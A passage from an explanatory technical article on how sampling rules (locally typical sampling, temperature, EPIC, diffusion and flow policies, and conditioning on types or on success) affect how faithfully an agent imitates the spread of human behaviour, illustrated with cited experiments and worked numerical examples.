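The centre of the peak is weak evidence for the theory. Entropy is average surprisal, so if a model's probabilities are right, the average difference is zero whatever the writers were trying to do. Plain samples from the model would have the same average. The sharpness of the peak is more informative, but part of it may come from steps where the next word is nearly certain. If one word has probability 0.99 and the only alternative has 0.01, the likely word's surprisal is 0.01 bits and the entropy is 0.08 bits. The difference is small because the writer had almost no choice, whatever the writer's aim. A stronger test would check whether the surprisal of people's words stays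 closer to the entropy than the surprisal of plain samples does.

Keeping the surprisal of every step close to the entropy can also produce runs outside the typical set. For the clerk who checks each form with probability 0.9, the surprisal of a check is 0.32 bits from the entropy, and that of a skip is 2.85 bits from it. With any threshold up to 0.9, locally typical sampling keeps only the check, so the agent checks every form in every batch. This run is the mode, which the typical set excludes.

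### Tests on stories and summaries

Meister and colleagues tested the rule with two sizes of GPT-2, trained further to write stories from short prompts, and with BART, a model trained to summarise news articles. For each rule and task, five crowdworkers rated each of 200 outputs from 1 to 5. The ratings below are for the larger story model, averaged over coherence, fluency and interest. (The averages in the published summary table carry the larger model's label but match the smaller model's scores.)

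| Source of stories | Average rating | Surprisal per token (bits) | Repetition | Steepness of word frequencies | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.39 | 4.0 | 0.28 | 1.09 | n/a |
| Plain sampling | 4.36 | 4.7 | 0.26 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 4.36 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Locally typical, 0.2 | 4.38 | 3.8 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.78 |
| Locally typical, 0.95 | 4.37 | 3.5 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.96 |

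Steepness measures how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones, so a higher value means heavier use of common words. MAUVE is an automatic score of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones, with a maximum of 1.

The ratings are too close to separate the rules. On the other measures, the best rule depends on which feature of human writing the stories should match. Locally typical sampling, which is built around surprisal, came closest to human surprisal with a threshold of 0.2. But at that setting its word frequencies were the least like people's in the table, and its MAUVE score was by far the lowest. Plain sampling used words about as often as people do, although its text was more surprising overall. With a threshold of 0.95, locally typical sampling was almost indistinguishable from nucleus sampling.

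The summaries also had similar scores. Those written by people scored 4.31, locally typical sampling at 0.95 scored 4.32, top-k with k = 30 scored 4.31 and plain sampling scored 4.29, each with a standard error of 0.03. Beam search scored highest, at 4.35. This fits the earlier finding that searching for probable outputs does less harm when there are fewer good answers, since a news article largely determines what its summary should say.

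Repetition changed much less with the threshold of locally typical sampling than with the settings of top-k and nucleus sampling, so a badly chosen threshold did less harm by that measure. *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (Sen, Sengupta and Dasgupta, 2025) argues that locally typical sampling still sometimes picks incoherent words in ambiguous contexts, and proposes adding scores for meaning.

### From words to actions

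Meister and colleagues' argument is about communication, and most actions do not communicate. A driver on an empty motorway stays in the lane even though doing so is predictable. People choose actions that suit the situation, and the theory gives no reason to think that they avoid very predictable or very surprising ones. In the complaint example, the apology is common because it suits half the cases. A rule that removes it for having too little surprisal would be applying a theory about word choice to the workers' decisions about how to handle complaints.

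Some actions carry messages, as when drivers signal, card players bid to inform their partners, or a support agent writes to customers. Even then, the argument applies more to the wording than to the decision. If an agent chooses an action before writing the message, its builder could use plain sampling for the choice and truncation for the text. Customers would get coherent messages, and the shares of apologies, refunds and escalations would match those of the workers the agent imitates. This is harder if the agent produces both in a single string of tokens, because a token that begins a sentence may also determine the decision.

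The result also depends on how the builder lists the actions. Suppose the apology has ten equally likely wordings and the builder counts each as a separate action with probability 0.05. The workers' behaviour is unchanged, but the entropy rises from 1.92 to 3.58 bits and the refund becomes the option closest to it. With a threshold of 0.3, locally typical sampling now keeps the refund and a few of the options at 0.05, and drops the voucher and the trace, the only two responses it kept before. Top-k and nucleus sampling also depend on the list, since a common action can fall below the cut-off once it is split into many versions. Plain sampling is unaffected, because the wordings still add up to 50 per cent.

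### Temperature for each step and for whole runs

Temperature avoids removing options, but applying it at each step can still change whole runs in unexpected ways. The first section contrasted it with the power distribution, which reshapes the probabilities of complete runs. With a power of 1/T, that distribution gives each action this weight:

weight of action a = p(a)^(1/T) × the sum over all continuations c of p(c | a)^(1/T)

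Applying temperature at each step leaves out the second factor. This makes no difference for the clerk, because the same possibilities follow a check and a skip, so the factor is equal for both. The omission matters when some actions lead to more varied futures than others.

Suppose a recruiter rejects 20 per cent of applicants at once and interviews the rest. An interview involves five further decisions, each with two equally likely outcomes, so it can continue in 32 ways. At T = 1/2, the second factor is 1 for a rejection, because it has only one continuation, and 32 × (1/32)² = 1/32 for an interview. The weights are 0.2² = 0.04 for a rejection and 0.8² / 32 = 0.02 for an interview, so an agent imitating the recruiter rejects two thirds of applicants.

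| Temperature | Rejected, applied at each step | Rejected, applied to whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 8% |

The two versions move the rejection rate in opposite directions. Lowering the temperature at each step favours the more common decision, while lowering it for whole runs favours the decision with the more predictable future. A builder who tunes the temperature to get one outcome right, such as how varied the interviews are, may therefore change the rejection rate without meaning to.

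### Entropy-aligned decoding

Ahmed and Singh ask why anyone would design a rule to favour the typical set when plain sampling already draws from it. Their answer is that plain sampling draws from the model's typical set, which may not be the same as people's. To see how far the two can drift apart, they compare the average surprisal that the model gives to people's text, H(p,q), with the average surprisal of the model's own samples, H(q). For runs of T steps with M options at each step, they use this bound from earlier work:

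|H(p,q) − H(q)| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (T ln M + ln(1/ε))

Here ε is a limit on the model's error per step, measured as the extra surprisal it gives to people's text compared with a perfect model. Suppose ε is 0.001, which is small. At 500 steps, the square root is about 1, and the right-hand side is larger than T ln M, the greatest entropy that any distribution over such runs can have, so the bound rules nothing out.

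The gap that Holtzman and colleagues measured between GPT-2's plain samples and human text suggests that the drift can happen, although a bound that rules nothing out does not prove that it does.

Ahmed and Singh's remedy, EPIC, estimates the entropy of the next few steps if the model were to choose each candidate token. It multiplies the token's probability by e^(−α × that entropy), rescales the results so they sum to 1, and samples from them. A positive α favours tokens with predictable futures, and a negative one favours tokens with varied futures. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and a future entropy of 1, and token B has probability 0.4 and a future entropy of 3, with both entropies in natural-log units. With α = 0.2, A's probability rises to 0.69 and B's falls to 0.31.

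The builder sets α by comparing the model with real text, or with text from a larger model. The best value makes the average future entropy after the model's choices equal to the average after the choices in that text. Ahmed and Singh prove that this value also gives the real text at least as high a likelihood as the original model did, because α = 0 would leave the model unchanged. This is a better basis for a representative agent than a truncation threshold chosen because the output read well. However, the proof compares choices only at points reached by following the real text, and an agent that has acted on its own for 500 steps may be in a situation that never occurs in that text.

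The single value of α also limits the method, because at any one setting the multiplier either always rises with entropy or always falls. It therefore cannot discourage both repetitive text, where entropy is too low, and gibberish, where entropy is too high, although Ahmed and Singh describe the method as reducing both.

Looking ahead at every token in the vocabulary would be very slow. EPIC instead draws the random numbers for the sample first, then uses limits on the possible entropies to discard tokens that can no longer be chosen. Ahmed and Singh estimate that about four look-ahead calculations per step are enough.

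They tested the method on stories, news summaries and the GSM8K mathematics problems. For the writing tasks, they used ChatGPT-5 to compare each rule's output with that of min-p at a temperature of 1.5.

| Rule | Preferred to min-p, stories | Preferred to min-p, summaries | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 58% | 56% | 85.4% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 54% | 49% | 72.0% |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 51% | 52% | 74.4% |
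| Locally typical, 0.95 | 43% | 49% | 74.4% |
| Temperature 1.5, no truncation | 0% | 2% | n/a |
| Greedy decoding | n/a | n/a | 79.3% |

The mathematics result comes from a random subset of the benchmark. All the reported percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 82. If the subset had 82 problems, EPIC solved 70 and greedy decoding solved 65. This difference is promising but comes from a small sample.

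Two other results bear more directly on representativeness because they concern the spread of outputs, which a judge comparing two stories at a time cannot see. The entropy of EPIC's text followed the target closely, while top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling stayed off target even after tuning. EPIC's stories also shared about as much wording with each other as stories by people did.

The tests leave out plain sampling at a temperature of 1, the rule that the paradox is about. The only untruncated sampling in the comparison used a temperature of 1.5, which mostly produced gibberish. So the results show that EPIC does better than several common rules, but not how much it improves on plain sampling.

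An agent's builder would also need to check how the correction changes decisions. In the recruiter example, an interview has a more varied future than a rejection, so an α of 0.2 with a look-ahead of five steps halves the interview's weight and raises the rejection rate from 20 to 33 per cent. If the policy already rejected applicants at the right rate and its excess entropy came only from the wording of its letters, EPIC could bring the average entropy closer to the recruiter's while rejecting applicants whom the recruiter would have interviewed.

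## Sampling continuous actions in robots and games

A support worker chooses among a few responses, but a driver chooses a steering angle, which can be any number in a range. A policy cannot list a separate probability for every angle, so its builder has to choose another form for its output. A poor choice can make representative behaviour impossible, whichever sampling rule is used.

### The average of two good actions

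The simplest policy outputs one action for each observation and is trained to minimise squared error, the square of the distance between its output and the recorded action. The output with the lowest average error is the mean of the recorded actions, which may be an action that nobody took. Suppose half of a group of cyclists pass an obstacle one metre to its left and half one metre to its right. A policy that always passes on the right matches half of them exactly and is two metres from the rest, so its average squared error is 2. A policy that rides straight into the obstacle is one metre from everyone, so its average squared error is only 1, and training favours it. Greedy decoding would at least return an action that many people took.

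The claw-machine policy that aimed between the toys failed in this way. Pearce and colleagues trained it on 20,000 simulated grabs. Each grab was a pair of continuous coordinates marking a random point on a toy in one of seven pictures.

Alternatively, a designer can divide each coordinate into bins, so that the policy chooses from a list and temperature and truncation work as usual. But if the policy predicts the two coordinates separately, it misses the correlation between them. With one toy at the top left and another at the bottom right, half of its samples would land in the two empty corners.

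### Drawing an action from noise

A diffusion policy avoids both problems by starting from random numbers and turning them into an action over many small steps. To train it, the builder mixes a recorded action a with random noise z:

noisy action = √ᾱ × a + √(1 − ᾱ) × z

Here ᾱ sets the noise level and runs from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). A network receives the noisy action, the observation and the noise level, and learns to predict z by minimising squared error.

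The network still learns an average, but only over the actions that could have produced that noisy value. In the cyclist example, left is −1, right is +1, and we simply add noise to these positions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a noisy value of 0.5 could have come from either side, and the average is 0.12. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same value almost certainly came from the right, and the average is 0.96. As the noise shrinks, each draw settles on one side. With an exact network and enough steps, the result is a draw from the demonstrators' distribution, so this procedure is the continuous counterpart of plain sampling.

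Real networks are not exact, and some draws are bad. People who use image generators can discard the failures, but a robot has to act on what it draws. Pearce and colleagues therefore propose two ways of screening. Diffusion-X runs extra denoising steps at the lowest noise level, which push each draw towards a denser region nearby. Diffusion-KDE draws many actions (100 in their main experiment), estimates how densely the draws are packed around each one, and keeps the action in the densest spot. (KDE stands for kernel density estimation, the method of measuring the packing.)

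In the claw-machine game, both methods still picked each toy some of the time, but varied less in where they grabbed it. That example favours Diffusion-KDE, because neither toy was the more common choice. If 60 per cent of people go right and 40 per cent go left, in equally tight clusters, the densest of 100 draws is on the right about 98 per cent of the time, so Diffusion-KDE behaves much like greedy decoding.

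Choosing the most densely packed draw can also favour an action that fewer people take. Suppose 60 per cent of people reach for a kettle along varied paths, with a standard deviation of 1, and 40 per cent reach for a microwave along nearly the same path, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a smoothing width of 0.4, the microwave draws are about 1.7 times as densely packed, so the agent nearly always reaches for the microwave. The escalation was chosen over the refund in the earlier example for the same reason.

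### The kitchen experiment

Pearce and colleagues tested these methods on 566 recordings of people using virtual reality to control a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The arm can do seven tasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. Each person did four of them in a set order, and the recordings contain 25 different orders in roughly equal numbers. Each action is a set of nine numbers that control how the arm's joints move.

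The researchers trained each policy three times and ran each trained version 100 times. They counted how often it completed at least four tasks, which people did in 98 per cent of recordings. They also compared the agents' task orders and the states they passed through with people's, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Two further measures were density, which is high when an agent's states lie where human states are plentiful, and coverage, which is the share of human states that have an agent state nearby.

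| Policy | Four tasks completed | Distance from human task orders | Distance from human states | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, squared error | 0.69 | 1.47 | 0.397 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Transformer, plain diffusion | 0.77 | 1.35 | 0.340 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, Diffusion-KDE | 0.89 | 1.31 | 0.418 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Transformer, Diffusion-X | 0.88 | 1.17 | 0.365 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
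| Smaller network, squared error | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.443 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Smaller network, plain diffusion | 0.68 | 1.31 | 0.373 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Smaller network, Diffusion-KDE | 0.79 | 1.60 | 0.439 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Smaller network, Diffusion-X | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.344 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Random subsets of the human runs | n/a | n/a | 0.223 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

With the transformer, Diffusion-KDE completed the most tasks, but the states it visited were further from human states than plain diffusion's and no closer than the squared-error policy's. Its high density and slightly lower coverage suggest that it kept to the most common human states and visited fewer of the others. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to a few task orders.

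Diffusion-X did nearly as well on completion and worsened state distance less. With the smaller network, it improved both measures. Perhaps the smaller network sampled more bad actions, so the extra steps had more to correct. The differences in state distance between Diffusion-X and plain diffusion are only about two standard errors over three training runs, so the results are only tentative guidance on when to use extra steps.

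Nearly all the people finished, so an agent that fails a quarter of the time represents them poorly, however varied its movements. But choosing by completion rate alone would have meant picking Diffusion-KDE, which had the worst state distance of the three diffusion methods on both networks.

### Aiming like one Counter-Strike player

The other test used *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a shooting game. The player stands on a platform and shoots computer-controlled enemies who rush towards it. The data are 45,000 moments from about 47 minutes of play by one highly skilled person. Each action combines two continuous mouse movements with a decision whether to click.

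Pearce and colleagues scored each agent by kills per minute and measured the distance between its actions and the player's, for single moments and for two-second sequences. These are the results with the better of their two image-processing networks.

| Policy | Kills per minute | Distance, single actions | Distance, two-second sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 17.8 | 5.5 | 48.9 |
| Clusters with corrections | 16.8 | 3.8 | 51.8 |
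| Plain diffusion | 19.0 | 6.3 | 50.4 |
| Diffusion-X | 24.0 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| Human player | 36.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The clustering policy, which picks one of 64 typical actions and then adjusts it, matched the player's single actions best but matched sequences of actions less well than squared error did. Matching how often a player makes each movement therefore does not guarantee matching how the player tracks a target. Diffusion-X had the best score and matched sequences best. Plain diffusion was further from the player than squared error on both distances, which suggests that its bad samples did more harm than squared error's averaging.

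All the agents had much higher distances than the human row. But that row compares samples from the same recordings, so even new games by the same player would probably score higher. The game ran at half speed to give the agents time to compute. Only one person provided demonstrations, so the test cannot show whether an agent preserves differences between people.

### Guidance and its preference for unusual actions

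Image generators commonly use classifier-free guidance to make a picture fit its prompt more closely. To apply it to actions, the builder trains the network both with and without the observation o, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions at every denoising step:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with o − w × prediction without o

At w = 0 this is plain diffusion. One might expect a larger w to favour common actions, as a low temperature does. Roughly, though, guidance gives each action this weight:

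weight of action a = p(a | o) × p(o | a)^w

The second factor is the probability of the observation given the action. It is high when people take that action in this situation and rarely in others.

Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a short path that has one junction, where 90 per cent of people go straight on and 10 per cent turn right. Everyone goes straight at the steps before and after it. Right turns happen only at the junction, so p(o | a) is 1 for a right turn but 0.9/2.9, or 0.31, for going straight. With these weights, guidance at w = 1 raises right turns from 10 to 26 per cent, and guidance at w = 4 raises them to 92 per cent. A temperature of 1/2 would cut them to about 1 per cent. Real samplers only approximate these weights and can produce actions that the distribution barely supports (Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv, 2026, *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion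 Policies*).

In the kitchen, 10 per cent of people turned on the bottom burner first.

| Guidance w | Four tasks completed | Bottom burner first | Failure or another first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 7% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 13% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 17% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 25% | 26% |

Weak guidance did little harm, but strong guidance made the agent choose an uncommon first task more than twice as often as people did, and almost stopped it from finishing. The human completion rate is 0.98 in the paper's main results but 0.63 in the table with these results, so completion rates from the two tables are not comparable.

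Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, use guidance for a purpose it suits better. Their Decision Diffuser conditions on what a run should achieve, such as a high total reward, so guidance favours runs that are peculiar to high reward. They combine this with low-temperature sampling, which shrinks the random noise, to extract high-likelihood trajectories from data that include many mediocre runs. That makes sense for an agent meant to perform well, but a representative agent should reproduce the mediocre runs too. (A builder who borrows their settings should note that a guidance weight of 1 in their formula means no guidance, the same as w = 0 here.)

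### Policies that have lost the alternatives

Sampling can only reproduce variety that the policy has learned. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. They started the block half a turn from its target, so that clockwise and anticlockwise turns worked equally well, and balanced the two directions in every training batch. They trained ten diffusion policies and ran each 50 times. On average, a policy turned the block in the same direction in 97.6 per cent of its runs, and eight of the ten policies never used the other direction. The more common direction differed from one training run to the next, so the bias did not come from the task.

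To find the cause, the researchers calculated the ideal denoiser directly from the recorded actions and ran it with the same sampler. The ideal denoiser used both directions about equally, so the problem came from learning, not from the sampler. Starting from the same 256 noise samples, it reached 174 different recorded action sequences, while the trained denoisers reached 2.6 on average.

Their remedy changes only the training, which ordinarily pairs each recorded action with random noise. It instead matches the actions in each batch to the nearest noise samples, so that different regions of noise come to lead to different actions. The split on Push-T improved to 65–35 with no loss of performance. On a task with four ways of rotating an object, the method restored one that the ordinary policy never used, but that way succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, and overall success fell from 87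 to 73 per cent. A builder may therefore have to choose between an agent that omits some human behaviours and one that includes them but performs them poorly.

The way people record demonstrations also reduces variety. The calculation in which 60 people took action A and 40 took B assumed that they all faced the same situation. In robot data, nearly every camera image occurs only once, paired with one action. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) argues that diffusion policies work like lookup tables, finding the nearest training image and returning its actions. When given pictures of cats and dogs, a diffusion policy still output an action sequence from its training data.

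In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task with four equally common kinds of valid action. They varied the number of training actions per observation while keeping the total at 1,000. With one action per observation, the policy learned only one kind at each, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 revealed almost no others. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, it used all four kinds about evenly at those observations. Training on a hundred times as much data also solved the problem without repeating any observations, because the policy could generalise from neighbouring ones.

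They got similar results in a simulated truck-unloading task by stopping at random moments and collecting ten different continuations from the demonstrator, a planning program. Adding noise to a policy trained on ordinary recordings worked less well. One such method matched the spread of the demonstrator's actions but caused more failures, because the noise made the robot imprecise instead of giving it the demonstrator's other options. Collecting the continuations took about 30 times the computation. A builder using human demonstrators in a simulator could restore the same moment for several people, which would also record how they differ.

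### How often averaging happens in practice

If most observations have only one recorded action, squared error has little to average. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared squared-error policies with flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, on 28 robot benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The squared-error policies did about as well except on a few tasks that needed high precision. Replacing the flow policy's random draws with the mean of 64 draws lowered success only from 0.99 to 0.97 on the kitchen task and from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T. If the policy had learned two separate clusters of actions, averaging them should have lowered success much more.

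The squared-error policies also completed the kitchen tasks in about as wide a variety of orders as the flow policies did over 1,000 runs. Pan and colleagues suggest that a policy can learn to switch sharply between actions when the observation changes slightly. Such a policy could match people's task orders over many runs while always doing the same thing in exactly the same scene.

This explains why squared error did fairly well on Pearce and colleagues' kitchen task and badly on their claw machine task, where each image was paired with nearly 3,000 different grabs. In the kitchen, Pearce and colleagues drew 200 actions from their diffusion policy at each moment of a run and saw two clusters when the arm was choosing between the kettle and the microwave, but Pan and colleagues found no distinct clusters at the start of a run. They used different models, and Pan and colleagues' policies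 planned several actions at once, so each group could be right about its own. A builder can check whether a policy's actions form clusters by drawing a few hundred at a known decision point and plotting them.

### Steps, noise and replanning

Flow policies also start from noise, but the network predicts the direction to travel towards an action, and the policy moves that way in one or more steps. The starting noise carries no information about which action to head for, so the first step points towards the average of all the actions, and a policy that takes only one step ends there. For the cyclists, an exact flow network with one step hits the obstacle every time. With two steps, 42 per cent of draws pass within half a metre of the obstacle's centre, and with ten steps only about one in 10,000 do. Rana, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *IMLE Policy*, saw the same failure on Push-T, where one-step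 flow matching averaged the left and right routes around the block.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies*, studied the number of sampling steps in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Using two steps instead of ten in a model called π0 halved the spread of the actions and hardly moved their centre, which resembles the effect of lowering the temperature. This was relatively safe because most of the scenes they examined showed no sign of more than one cluster of actions. They then measured success on long simulated tasks, with the robot making a new plan after either 5 or 20 actions.

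| Sampling in π0 | Success, new plan every 5 actions | Success, new plan every 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 81.2% | 86.9% |
| Two steps | 78.5% | 90.5% |
| Ten steps, starting noise rescaled | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Two steps, starting noise rescaled | 70.9% | 77.8% |
| Ten steps, same noise for every plan | 42.3% | 75.0% |
| Two steps, same noise for every plan | 72.9% | 89.3% |

Yang and colleagues argue that varied draws help when the robot replans often, since it can try something else if it gets stuck, but lead it astray when it commits to one plan for longer. The bottom rows show that reusing the same noise throughout a run, which a builder might do to give the agent a steady habit such as always passing on the left, nearly halved the success rate with ten steps and frequent replanning. All of these figures measure success, not how closely the robot's movements resembled the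 demonstrators'.

A better way to keep an agent from switching course midway is to compare new plans with the old one. Rana and colleagues draw a batch of new plans each time and choose the one closest to the unfinished part of the old plan, but occasionally choose at random so that the robot can abandon a bad plan. The batch has to be large enough to include rare choices. If 10 per cent of people go left and the robot has just started left, a batch of 10 has a 35 per cent chance of containing no plan that continues left, and the robot would then turn right. With 50 plans, the chance is about 0.5 per cent.

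## Choosing what to condition the policy on

As in the example of the cyclists, a policy can take every action with the right frequency and still produce runs that almost nobody would. Suppose half of a city's drivers are cautious and let a waiting car in with probability 0.9, while the other half are aggressive and do so with probability 0.1. A policy whose only input is the road ahead learns the average, 0.5, and with plain sampling it lets cars in as often as the drivers do overall.

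Over ten such choices, though, nine or more are alike in 74 per cent of the drivers' runs but only 2 per cent of the policy's. The policy yields exactly five times in a quarter of its runs, while drivers do so in about one run in 670. Changing the temperature has no effect, because a 50–50 split stays the same at every temperature, so the policy needs more information.

### Remembering earlier choices or drawing a type

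One option is to let the policy see its own earlier choices. Suppose half the drivers it imitates are cautious and yield 90% of the time, while the other half are aggressive and yield 10% of the time. The policy is then equally likely to yield or not on its first choice. If it yields, the odds are 9 to 1 that a driver who did so is cautious, so the probability of yielding next time is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two yields, it is 0.89. Alternatively, the builder can draw a type, cautious or aggressive, at the start of each run and condition the policy on it until the end.

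| Policy | All ten alike | Nine or more alike | Five of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drivers themselves | 35% | 74% | 0.1% |
| No memory, plain sampling | 0.2% | 2% | 25% |
| Sees only its last choice, plain sampling | 17% | 31% | 11% |
| Sees all its choices, plain sampling | 35% | 74% | 0.1% |
| Type drawn once per run, plain sampling | 35% | 74% | 0.1% |
| Type drawn once per run, greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | 0% |

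Conditioning the policy on either the full history or a type drawn once per run reproduces the drivers exactly. Conditioning on a short memory fixes less than half of the problem, and redrawing the type at every choice would fix none of it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable action, so its cautious driver never refuses anyone.

Conditioning on history has the advantage that nobody has to define the types. It also lets the builder test whether types exist. In this example it lowers the average surprisal of a ten-choice run from 10 bits to 5.7, and a similar drop on held-out runs shows that the demonstrators have habits the policy was missing. Conditioning on a type gives the builder more control. The builder can also keep the type the same from one day to the next, which isn't possible with history alone if the policy's memory is cleared each day.

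The types have to be sampled in their true proportions, and the builder has to decide whether those are proportions of people or of trips. If half of drivers are aggressive and they each make twice as many trips as the others, they account for two thirds of the recorded trips. A traffic simulation needs the share of trips, while a study of what drivers are like needs the share of people.

In *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors*, Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues (2025) conditioned a policy on types of behaviour that nobody had labelled. They gave each recorded run its own vector of ten numbers, which training adjusted along with the policy. The agent picked one of these vectors at random and kept it for the whole run. The researchers then compared how often agents and people took each route, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 2 for no overlap.

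| Task | Behaviour cloning | Diffusion transformer | One vector per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 2 routes | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Maze, 12 routes, unevenly used | 1.74 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Robot avoiding obstacles, 24 routes | 1.92 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Robot pushing a box, 2 ways | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The cloning baseline is weak. An agent that always takes the same one of 24 equally common routes gets a distance of 1.92, and an agent that always takes the same one of two gets 1.00. The diffusion transformer, a design from Pearce and colleagues, is a fairer comparison, and the agent using the vectors achieved a lower distance on all four tasks. However, on the box task, where the starting position varied, that agent succeeded in only 55 per cent of runs, against 85 per cent for the diffusion transformer.

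### Skill, identity and goals

Any condition splits the demonstrators' runs into groups. The agent's runs together represent the whole population if the builder samples the condition in the proportions in which it occurs, but only one group if the builder fixes it.

Conditioning on skill, as Allie does with chess ratings, keeps the variety among people of the same level. But if every copy of the agent gets the average rating, the spread between levels is lost, and the population contains no beginners or masters.

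Individual identity is the most specific thing to condition on, and usually has the least data per condition. Suppose every driver has a 50% chance of yielding each time, and the builder has ten recorded choices from each. About a third of the drivers will have yielded at most three times or at least seven, by chance. A policy that fits each driver's record closely will treat these chance differences as stable traits, and its simulated population will vary more than the real one. The vectors that Petitbois and colleagues fit to single runs may also capture chance differences.

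Training an agent to match a label such as "cautious" can also exaggerate the labelled behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) rewards an agent for actions that probably contribute to a labelled style, and puts style ahead of task performance. If a cautious driver yields nine times in ten, an agent rewarded for looking cautious still has a reason to yield every time. Guidance similarly pushed diffusion policies towards distinctive actions.

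It is safe to condition the policy on a goal, such as a destination, if the person chose it before setting out. Often the records don't state goals, so the builder uses the place where each run ended instead. That place also depends on what happened along the way.

### Asking for successful behaviour

Builders often condition on skill or success because they want a better agent, but this makes the agent imitate a subgroup of people, including traits the builders didn't ask for. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of runs from cautious and aggressive drivers, and the cautious drivers arrive on time in 40 per cent of their runs and the aggressive ones in 80 per cent. Two thirds of the punctual runs then come from aggressive drivers. A policy that imitates only the punctual runs lets other cars in 37 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a policy that imitates all the runs.

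For a single decision, the size of the shift follows from Bayes' rule:

new probability of an action = old probability × success rate after that action / overall success rate

Suppose support workers give a refund 60 per cent of the time and escalate 40 per cent, and that 90 per cent of customers are satisfied after a refund and 45 per cent after an escalation. Overall, 72 per cent of customers are satisfied. Conditioning the policy on satisfaction raises the share of refunds to 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.72, or 75 per cent. Satisfaction then rises to 78.75 per cent, a relative gain of 9.4 per cent.

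*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that this gain always equals the policy's chi-squared divergence from the original behaviour. This divergence is the sum of (new − old)²/old over the actions, which here is 0.15²/0.6 + 0.15²/0.4 = 0.094. In longer runs, the equality holds at each state for the gain from changing only the decision made there. An agent therefore cannot improve by conditioning on success and stay representative. Where the choice of action hardly affects success, conditioning on success barely changes behaviour. In the paper's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and conditioning moves an even split between them to 49.5–50.5.

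Repeated rounds of selecting successes and retraining remove this protection. In the example, each further round doubles the odds of a refund over an escalation, so after five rounds the agent gives refunds 98 per cent of the time. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated success conditioning converges to an optimal policy in a broad class of decision problems. Developers of language models use related methods when they train a model on its own correct answers. A model that has been through many such rounds is a poor starting point for simulating people who make mistakes.

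### Selecting luck

When outcomes depend partly on chance, selecting successful runs also selects for good luck, as in the gambling game from Paster and colleagues. Suppose 70 per cent of commuters take a bus that always needs 30 minutes. The rest drive, which takes 20 minutes on half of all days and 60 on the other half. Every 20-minute commute in the records is a drive, so a policy conditioned on arriving in 20 minutes always drives, and takes 40 minutes on average. An unconditioned policy would match the commuters' average of 33 minutes. The conditioned policy is therefore both less representative and slower.

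Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained on unlimited data and conditioned on an outcome can reliably reach that outcome only if selecting runs with that outcome leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged, given the actions. The commuter example does not meet this condition, because the roads were clear on every selected day but are clear on only half of all days.

Conditioning on exceptional results makes the problem worse because it can favour erratic options over reliable ones. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives an example with one reliable option, whose return averages 0.9, and 99 erratic ones that average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. Conditioning on a moderately high threshold selects the reliable option, but at a threshold of 0.99 that option qualifies only about 1.5 per cent of the time, while the most erratic kind qualifies about 14 per cent of the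 time.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts recorded runs into groups. It trains the grouping so that a run's group helps as much as possible to predict the person's actions but doesn't help to predict the environment's next event. It then labels each run with its group's average return. The commuters would form a bus group averaging 30 minutes and a car group averaging 40, and a policy asked for the fastest average would take the bus. ESPER raised the best score from 0.80 to 0.99 in a version of Connect Four with a partly random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in a version of the puzzle 2048. The best possible average score in both games is 1.

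*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that the learned groups can still contain chance events that the policy cannot reproduce. Even a perfect grouping only removes the effect of luck. If seven in ten commuters take the bus and three drive, an agent that always takes the bus behaves sensibly but leaves out the drivers. To represent them, the builder would sample the groups in their recorded proportions, 70 to 30, which amounts to sampling one type of commuter for each run.

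### Types inferred from recorded futures

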